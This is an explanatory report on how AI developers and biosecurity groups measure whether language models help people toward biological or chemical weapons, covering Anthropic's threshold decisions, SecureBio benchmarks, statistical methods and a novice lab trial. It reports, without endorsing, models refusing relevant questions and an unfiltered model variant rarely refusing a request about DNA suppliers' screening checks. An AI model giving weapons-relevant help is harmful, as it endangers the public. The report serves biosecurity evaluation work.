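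Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the internet-only score of 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached a ratio above 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since that would raise the average to 105%. A fivefold threshold makes more sense for the chance of carrying out an attack, which starts close to zero, than for scores on a plan.

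Anthropic reported a score of 63% for Opus 4, with a range of 13 points either side. That range includes the 70% Opus 4 would have needed to reach the lower threshold of 2.8.

### The decision to activate ASL-3

Anthropic's safety policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measured this help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

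Most of Anthropic's tests were *rule-out* tests, where a poor result lets Anthropic conclude that a model is below the threshold. A *rule-in* test has a higher bar, is harder to run and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. As Anthropic later explained, doing well on a rule-out test only means that the test can no longer show the model to be safe, not that the model has crossed the threshold.

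On the trial result alone, Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, because 2.53 is below 2.8. But Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", and it had other reasons for concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long automated virology tasks. Scores above 0.80 counted as evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and scores below 0.50 as evidence that it had not. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which included measures to stop it helping with biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

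Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the same two tasks, also too high for a clear rule-out, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. Both decisions therefore involved judgement, and the trial was only part of the evidence.

Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it did not find that the model had crossed it. That would have required evidence that people with basic training could get significantly closer to a working weapon with the model than without it. The result depended on the limits of the tests as well as on the model. Anthropic called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional", and later repeated that it could no longer confidently rule out the model's ability to help such people. Ho and Berg thought the published tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs, but considered the decision largely justified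 because the same tests made the risk plausible.

Like OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent, the decision tells us little about how much the model helps.

### The expert trials, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Opus 4 was already at ASL-3, so Anthropic next tested whether newer models had reached ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. It used a harder on-paper task, in which people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a complete laboratory plan for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which included 18 possible *critical failures*, any one of which would probably make the plan useless.

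| Model | Days allowed | Score with model | Internet-only score | Uplift ratio | Critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 4.3 |

The internet-only scores for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are Anthropic's scores divided by its ratios, and the ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.64 divided by 0.37.

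Anthropic published the figures for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together in November 2025. Before the trial, it had registered two results that would count as an important signal of rising capability: a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold, as its users scored 0.668 and 0.68 would have been enough. Anthropic described both thresholds as highly conservative, since a plan with even one critical failure would probably not work.

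In February 2026 Anthropic reported that people using the newer Opus 4.6 had scored lower and made more critical failures than those using Opus 4.5, though they also had three days instead of four. The same system card put the Opus 4.5 score at 0.61, down from 0.668 three months earlier. Anthropic may have had the plans graded again, since in November it had been asking more virologists for feedback on the trial. It also made its threshold for concern much harder to meet by lowering it from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, on the grounds that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory.

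Two months later, Anthropic gave the task to 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had not released to the public. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures. That average would have met the November threshold but fell well short of the February one. No participant produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical failures, the same number as the best plan written with Opus 4.6.

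Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview alone on the task five times, with extra tools. Its plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the plans biologists wrote with its help. The biologists may have added little to what the model could already do, but five runs are too few to tell.

In November and February, Anthropic had listed the trial among its tests for ASL-4. But in April it listed the trial under known biological weapons, because the virus and the method for reconstructing it had already been published.

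### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. It kept the term ASL for sets of safeguards but replaced the capability thresholds. The system card for Mythos Preview was the first to use the new thresholds.

*CB-1* is close to the old ASL-3 threshold but covers only chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons of these kinds with the potential for catastrophic damage. *CB-2* concerns new weapons. Under the April 2026 definition, a model has CB-2 capabilities if it can significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19.

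Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, and it applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model had not passed CB-2, but acknowledged that, read literally, the CB-2 definition already fitted Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made the teams described in it more productive. Anthropic said it had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert.

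In June Anthropic rewrote the definition to match. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which it released to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5, fell short, but called this judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon. Under the April wording, that sounds a lot like significant help. The April and June findings of "not CB-2" are therefore based on somewhat different definitions.

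The virus trial was not among the tests for Mythos 5. Anthropic used three other exercises with people:

- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.
- Ten chemists with doctorates worked alone on a chemical task, seven with the model and three with only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better.
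- Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were not.

Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest sign of CB-2 capability. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggested to Anthropic that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, though, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. All six pairs used the model, so the exercise can't show that specialists would have won without it, and the time saved was estimated rather than measured against a comparison group.

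In June, Anthropic said it was treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it could not be fully confident. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have them, meaning the model could give significant help to people with basic training. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out such help.

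The human trials in Anthropic's system cards from November 2025 to June 2026 don't directly test for CB-1 capability, because they recruited people with doctorates or teams that included one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead relied partly on experts' ratings of the model's uplift. It treated a median of at least 2 out of 4 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and the median was 2.

Some releases did not need a fresh judgement, because a finding about a company's strongest model can cover weaker ones released later. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. However, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* already introduces a successor to Mythos 5.1.

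### Why a lower ratio need not mean a weaker model

The decline in Anthropic's ratios, from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.73 for Mythos Preview, is not good evidence that the models became less helpful. Opus 4 alone had a ratio of 2.53 in the novice trial and 1.82 in the expert trial, which used different people and a different task.

Much else changed between rounds:

- **People.** Novices took part in the trial of May 2025 and people with doctorate-level expertise in the virus trials. For Mythos 5, some participants worked in mixed teams.
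- **Task and time.** An acquisition plan gave way to a laboratory plan for a virus, and then to attack scenarios and a crop disease. In the virus trials, people had two, three or four days.
- **Marking.** Deloitte updated the rubric for the novice trial, and the score for Opus 4.5 in the virus trial changed between cards. Anthropic also changed the number of critical failures that would count as a warning.
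- **Comparison group.** Eleven people used only the internet in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the Mythos Preview trial. The exercises with attack scenarios and the crop disease had no internet-only group.

In the virus trials, the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on the comparison group, even when the task stays the same. Plans by people using Mythos Preview scored 0.64, which is 1.7 times the internet-only score of 0.37 from the same round. The same score is 1.9 times the internet-only score from the Opus 4.5 round and 2.3 times the one from the Opus 4 round. Only the last ratio is above the threshold of 2 that Anthropic set in November.

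Internet-only scores rose from 0.27 in the Opus 4 round to 0.34 and then 0.37. Extra time probably explains some of the rise, as Anthropic noted when it compared each model only with its own control group. Later participants may also have been more skilled, or found more AI-written help on the web.

The ratio is also unstable because the group without a model had only six people. If one of them had scored 0.2 higher, the group's average would have been about 0.40, and the ratio for Mythos Preview would have dropped from 1.7 to 1.6.

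Users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.8 for users of Opus 4.5 in November's figures and 5.6 in February's, although they had a day less. This suggests that Mythos Preview was more useful. Their score was lower than the 0.668 that Anthropic first gave for Opus 4.5 but higher than the revised 0.61, so whether the average plan got better or worse depends on which card's figure is used.

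### Old and new models in the same trial

Testing an old model and a new one in the same trial removes differences between rounds. In May 2025, the groups with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared one internet-only group, so the gap of 21 percentage points between them probably reflects the models. But this did not compare an old model with a new one, because Anthropic released both together. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version that was probably weaker than the final one. Sonnet 3.7, the older model, was tested in a previous round.

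Anthropic compared the results of its Mythos Preview trial with those of ten people who had used Opus 4.6, but it probably did not assign people at random between the two models. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures, exactly the figure Anthropic had published in February, so these were probably the February participants and not a new group. Both groups had 16 working hours over three days. The Opus 4.6 group scored about 1.4 times the internet-only score of 0.37, and the Mythos Preview group scored 1.7 times. Anthropic described the gap between Mythos Preview and the internet as significant, but said only that plans written with Mythos Preview were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6.

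In a February 2026 trial, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Some used Opus 4.5, some used Opus 4.6, and the rest had only the internet. The groups with a model scored about twice as high as the internet-only group, and there was no significant difference between the two models. However, the trial was too small to show much about whether Opus 4.6 was better. Even if ten people had used each model, the trial would have reliably detected only a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is a large improvement to expect from a model released three months after its predecessor.

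Some of the experts who rated Mythos Preview had also tested Opus 4.6. Two of them gave the newer model a higher feasibility score on the same scenario.

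## Biology benchmarks rerun on each new model

Anthropic needed new participants for every trial, which made the rounds hard to compare. A benchmark needs people mainly at the start, to write the questions and to set a human score for comparison. After that, researchers can give the same questions to each new model within days. They can also test older models that are still available.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent the company preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it delivered the final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. The public summary appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the release, whereas the hypothetical trial in the first section took nine months.

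### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question presents a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of help a researcher gets from an experienced colleague, which exam questions about facts don't capture.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio made its virology test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Of these, 68 wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of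 which include an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

Virologists then answered questions matched to the areas they said they knew best. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. In SecureBio's multiple-answer format, a test-taker has to select every correct option to score. SecureBio notes that each official answer is a consensus among a few virologists. The 22.1% average therefore means that individual experts often miss what their colleagues would agree on, and a model trained on the writing of a whole field may be better at finding that agreement. A group of virologists working together would be a tougher comparison, and in March 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 to study such a group, according to *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025).

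SecureBio and its partners, including the Center for AI Safety and the MIT Media Lab, announced the results in April 2025, and the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) recorded them that month. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. It also outscored 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each one on the questions that person had answered.

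SecureBio also ran the finished test on older models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. A month earlier, RAND and OpenAI had published trials that found no significant uplift. The results don't conflict, since the trials measured people writing plans. But nobody knew Gemini's result until 14 months after its release, because the test had not been finished.

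Later models have scored higher. The figures below for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeoverBench's public tracker, *Biological weapons development*, and the others come from SecureBio.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – |
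| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 (pre-release test) | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. Scores on the test can still rise, but the percentage of experts beaten can no longer show improvement over these models, because a model that scores 70% next year will also beat 100% of the experts.

### Other biology tests

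In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only questions from the VCT. The best score on the VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period he covered. The best scores more than doubled on three others, a set of graduate-level biology questions and two parts of LAB-Bench, which covers research tasks such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. Without tools, the best models beat the experts on the VCT questions, the graduate-level questions and one of the LAB-Bench parts.

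Justen put the eight benchmarks on a common footing with a simple formula:

(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score)

A result of 0 means the model matches the experts, and 1 means a perfect score. On the full VCT, the formula gives about 0.28 for o3 and 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Both figures use the experts' average on their chosen questions as if it were their average on the whole test.

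Ho and Berg considered the VCT substantially more informative about misuse than LAB-Bench or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, two other benchmarks that developers often report. Many questions in the Proxy read like a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published procedures, but someone planning harm could look up the correct version.

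Newer benchmarks have models carry out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as *agents*, meaning they could write code, run it and use other software. Its three tasks cover programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each. Their average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1. The models beat the median biologist on all three tasks when they did not refuse to answer.

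Only 9 to 13 biologists attempted each task, and their scores varied a lot. All three tasks also involved programming, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the biologists fell furthest behind the models on that part. The gap may therefore owe as much to the models' coding as to their biology. The biologists did best, relative to the models, on the task with the least published guidance. SecureBio also says that the tasks cover a small part of what an attacker would need to do, and that the results don't show that AI has definitively made a biological weapon easier to develop.

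### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten of their runs, so the task can't show whether one is much better than the other at this kind of work.

Researchers define saturation differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the best models pass 90%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a single question as saturated when the three strongest models in a reference group all answer it correctly on the first attempt. The second definition is more useful for biology, because a benchmark whose average score has barely changed can still contain a few questions that distinguish the best models.

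Most biology benchmarks saturated quickly. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy were largely saturated but the VCT was not. In December, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

Some benchmark designs seem to last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks from many fields and found that those with more questions were less saturated. Benchmarks compiled by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age. Asking for open-ended answers made no meaningful difference. The VCT, with 322 questions by experts, fits this pattern, and so does ABC-Bench, which has at most ten versions of each task. But older benchmarks are generally more saturated, and it is hard to separate the effects of design and age.

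Benchmark scores can also stop rising before they reach 100%. SecureBio noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses marks. This makes recent VCT scores hard to interpret. In April 2025, o3 scored ten points higher than a model released six months earlier, but GPT-5.5, tested a year after o3, scored only eight points higher than o3. The models' progress in virology may have slowed, or the remaining questions may be much harder or have faulty answers. Researchers can't tell which from the average score, so they have to look at the questions one by one.

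### Item response theory and RAND's 2026 study

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, to find out what models can do now that they could not do before.

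In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

In an invented example, an older model has an ability of 1 and a newer one has an ability of 2. On a task with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, the older model has θ − b = −1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.5, which the formula converts to an 18% chance of success. The newer model has θ − b = 0 and a 50% chance. The table adds three other invented tasks.

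| Invented task | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Older model (θ = 1) | Newer model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 2 | 1.5 | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| Hard, weakly related to ability | 2 | 0.3 | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| Far too hard | 6 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Only the second task clearly separates the two models. Both almost always solve the first and almost never solve the last, and results on the third depend too much on things other than ability. Testers calculate how much information a task gives about a model's ability as a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the task and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. For the newer model, this is 0.56 for the hard task and about 0.0055 for the easy one, so one hard task gives about as much information as 100 easy ones.

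The average score can hide the difference. Suppose a benchmark contains 90 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones. The older model would score about 91% and the newer one about 95%, which looks like a small improvement on a saturated test even though the newer model solves almost three times as many of the hard tasks.

Ellison and colleagues similarly found that many tasks in the biology benchmarks no longer give any information about the latest models. The remaining tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk.

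Some of this is expected, because once models solve nearly all the easy tasks, they can only improve on the hard ones. Their improvement on hard tasks thought to be relevant to weapons is more worrying. However, people judged which tasks are relevant by reasoning about what an attacker would need. Difficulty here also means difficulty for models, so a task that most models fail would not necessarily stop a person.

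The method also makes assumptions that biology benchmarks can violate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that tasks should be independent, meaning that for a model of a given ability, success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. The ten versions of an ABC-Bench task differ only in small details, so a model that solves one will probably solve the rest. Counting them as ten separate results would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Most versions of the theory also give each model a single ability, which doesn't fit a model that reads text well but misreads photographs of cell cultures.

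### Linking old and new benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the new scores don't continue the old series. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares this to a battery of tests that keeps moving. To link the two sets of scores, researchers need some tasks that appear in both benchmarks or some models tested on both.

Suppose a 2024 model scored 50% on an old benchmark. A 2025 model scored 90% on the old benchmark and 40% on a new one, and a 2026 model, tested only on the new one, scored 60%. Researchers can convert each score to its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, which is a(θ − b) in the formula above.

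| Model | Old benchmark | Log-odds | New benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50% | 0 | – | – |
| 2025 model | 90% | 2.20 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 2026 model | – | – | 60% | 0.41 |

The 2025 model was scored on both benchmarks, and its log-odds are 2.60 lower on the new one, so the new benchmark is harder by that amount. Adding 2.60 to the 2026 model's 0.41 gives 3.01 on the old scale, which corresponds to a score of 95%. On that scale, the models improved by 2.20 in the first year and 0.81 in the second, though scores on the old benchmark would have risen only five points in the second year.

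This calculation treats each benchmark as one large task and assumes that both benchmarks have the same discrimination. If several models have been tested on both, researchers can estimate the discrimination as well. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks in this way when it calculates its Capabilities Index. Multiple-choice tests need a further adjustment because models can guess. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a variant of Epoch AI's index, the curve for an exam with four options starts at 25%.

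SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, based on Epoch AI's method, on a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. It runs every model with the same settings, which makes the overlaps between benchmarks more reliable. The VCT is a good candidate for linking results across companies because, according to TakeoverBench, developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ho and Berg pointed out that without shared tests, we rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's benchmark.

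### What breaks the link

Leaked answers are the most obvious problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a developer's training data, the model may remember them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* lists this *contamination* among the major threats to AI evaluation. In the example above, suppose the 2026 model had seen some of the answers and scored 80% instead of 60%. Its gain over the 2025 model would appear to be 1.79, more than double the true figure of 0.81, and the estimates for every later model linked through it could be wrong too.

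It isn't clear how much of the saturation of biology benchmarks is due to leaks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks, which suggests leaks are not the main cause, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. Item response theory may help check individual models for leaks, because a model that solves very hard tasks but fails easier ones doesn't fit the expected pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used such patterns, on tests of models' safety behaviour, to detect when a company had changed the model behind an unchanged service.

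If researchers tested the 2025 model without tools and the 2026 model with them, part of the apparent progress comes from the tools. Researchers who fail to get the newer model's best performance will miss real progress.

Refusals make it harder to compare models' biology scores, because models most often decline the most relevant questions. SecureBio usually reports *refusal-corrected* scores, which leave out the questions a model refused. In its tests for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% by this measure on a set of 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge and refused about 16% of them. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused about 5%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would lower GPT-5.2 Pro's score to about 53% and GPT-5.5's to about 51%, reducing GPT-5.2 Pro's lead from ten points to two or three.

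Scores corrected for refusals are also biased, because models don't refuse at random. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human viruses, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. In ABC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the DNA design task after refusing over half of the requests. Three of the eight models, including Opus 4.6, refused every request on the task about suppliers' checks, so they have no score for it.

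Developers can change how often a model refuses from one version to the next without changing its underlying knowledge. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters off, rarely refused that task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time. Both variants used the same underlying model, so the difference in their raw scores would not reflect a difference in biological ability. SecureBio found "mixed changes" in ability from earlier models and no distinct jump.

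The link can also hold statistically while the tests stop measuring the real obstacles. If models already answer most written questions about laboratory work, an attacker's remaining difficulties are in other areas, such as obtaining equipment or carrying out a delicate procedure by hand. Scores on written tests would keep rising without measuring any of these. Cai acknowledged that the VCT is limited to a single question and answer, whereas a real user would come back with new results and further questions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what these evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

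The human baseline also goes out of date, for the same reason an internet-only group's results do. SecureBio's virologists had internet access when they scored 22.1%, so that score reflects only what experts could do with the internet as it was then.

### What a low score can rule out

Like Anthropic's rule-out tests, a biology benchmark is most informative when a model does badly. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it probably can't guide a beginner through the work. Ho and Berg regard good results as highly ambiguous. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, although benchmark results have improved, it is still unclear whether scores predict what novices achieve.

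A low score is reassuring only if the test measures something an attacker would need from the model. A model that fails at interpreting photographs, for example, could still help with anything that can be put in words. The researchers also have to get the model's best performance and correct for refusals.

The leading models now score low on few biology benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat all the experts on the VCT and on two similar SecureBio tests, one on molecular biology and one on dangerous human viruses. On the set of 96 questions about rare expert knowledge, it beat everyone except one person, who had answered only two of the questions.

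Researchers can still write harder tests. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) introduced a benchmark in August that asks agents to do the data analysis for a complete research study, whereas most existing scientific benchmarks use analyses that would take a person about an hour. But this is ordinary research, and a model that fails at it could still teach standard laboratory methods well. Cai has said that SecureBio wants to develop tests that go beyond human experts, and models will probably still be able to score low on these. Such tests would be useful for judging whether a model could help a specialist do something new. Low scores on them would rule out very little of the help a novice needs, because that help is mostly at the level of the tests that models have already saturated.

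## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer written questions about virology experiments better than most virologists, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do the experiments. Hong and colleagues tested this that summer with 153 novices in a working laboratory. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The trial is the largest public wet-lab test of AI's help to novices, and its main result was that the novices with AI did no better than those without it.

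### What the novices did

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site recruited participants around Boston and accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so most lacked laboratory skills more than scientific education.

Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of its members later admitted using an AI tool during the study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

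The five tasks resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first, a warm-up, was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three "core" tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one in the next.

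Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Unlike an attacker, they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they also could not study at home in the evenings.

The graders did not know who had used AI. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two coordinators who did no grading mixed the samples from both groups. Active Site registered its main measure before the trial started, and its analysis plan before it learned which participants were in which group. After the last session, but still before learning this, it cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth because participants had been given too little material to reach the original mark reliably.

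The models ran without *safety classifiers*, filters that can block questions about dangerous biology. They could still refuse because of their training, but participants asked about harmless laboratory work, so refusals are less likely to explain a poor result here than in RAND's 2024 trial.

### Results by task

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, and the difference of −1.4 percentage points was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.76).

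| Task | Internet only | With AI | Uplift ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
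| Measuring RNA | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). This is one suggestive result among several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even a mild correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required p < 0.0125.

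The group with AI was ahead on two of the three core tasks but behind on completing all three, because the people who passed one task were often not the people who passed another. Active Site let people attempt the virus task only after they had succeeded at growing cells, so anyone who both produced a virus and assembled the DNA had completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI, 14 people produced a virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet-only group, nine produced a virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If one more person with AI and one fewer person in the internet-only group had done both, the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's would have been 1.2 instead of 0.79.

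Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks. Righetti, a senior author of the study, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) that this should not be dismissed. Five of the nine had no AI, so some beginners can complete these tasks with search engines and videos.

### Progress through the steps

A pass or fail result doesn't show how far people got in a task, so Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as starting the task or asking for the right materials. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on 21 of the steps. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA.

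Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. A more cautious analysis used a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps. For each task, it estimated the probability that people with AI were more likely to get further, and the four estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. Hong and colleagues had also chosen one milestone per task in advance. More people with AI reached it when growing cells (75% against 64%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring RNA (18% against 9%). On the virus task, 13% of each group reached it. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

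AI seems to have helped people get started. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Joe Torres, Active Site's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to choose DNA fragments, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since gone through the transcripts to see how much these errors mattered.

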